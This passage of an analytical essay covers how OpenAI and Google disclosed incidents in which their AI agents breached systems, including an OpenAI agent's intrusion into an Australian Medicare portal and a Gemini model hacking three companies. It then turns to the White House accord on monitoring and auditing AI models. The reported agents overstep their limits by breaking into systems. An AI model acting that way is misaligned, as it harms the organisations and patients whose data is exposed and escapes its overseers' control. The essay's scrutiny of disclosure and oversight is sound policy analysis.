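| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
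| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has learned of it | 92 |

Somebody at OpenAI knew for at least 38 of the 92 days. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before warning anyone, and that it had since learned to warn people with partial information. OpenAI had set the standard of proof for a warning too high. Services Australia could have started securing its portal in August based on a suspicion, and an unnecessary warning would have wasted a few days of its work.

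The email said that OpenAI's review had found "no evidence" that the model accessed patients' records. This is better than Kehoe's defence of leaded petrol, because OpenAI had logs of what its agent did and offered to share supporting evidence. But the Australian government had no opportunity to check the finding for 83 days.

OpenAI deserves some credit for sending the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" otherwise. A company determined to hide its failures would have kept quiet, so the disclosure is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI was not determined to hide its own. Google's disclosure is weaker evidence of openness. Its Gemini model hacked into three companies in May, and KTVU's list of incidents records that Google revealed this in September, after an inquiry from the Wall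 Street Journal.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of past runs, and it now spends more than $500,000 a day on such reviews. It has notified more than 100 organisations, so the danger was more widespread than anyone outside the company had known. OpenAI has become better at noticing the danger, but often does so only weeks after the event. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. This would give companies a reason to be prompt that doesn't depend on their goodwill.

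### The White House accord

The American government has mostly relied on companies' goodwill so far. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page long. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have independent board members review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

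The commitments have since become more specific. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have board committees review their compliance by that date (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Anthropic separately plans a policy on the pace of its research by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

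It is easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor, but this is weak evidence of safety. It would be much better evidence if an audit criticised the company and the company then delayed one of its models. An audit's value also depends on how much access the auditors have. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz writes that neither has fully delivered it, partly to protect trade secrets.

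Other pressures may give the companies stronger reasons to act. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, is investigating several of them, and a government task force is considering how existing liability law applies. Amodei wants Congress to require audits and to block the training or release of models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities. His support is useful evidence that such a law would be workable, but Congress has not passed one.

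The Montreal Protocol was also weak at first. It required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, and governments tightened it within three years as measurements showed the problem getting worse. They could do that because any competent laboratory could measure CFCs in the air without DuPont's permission. The companies that build advanced AI models hold most of the evidence about them, so the accord is unlikely to develop in the same way unless outsiders can examine the models.
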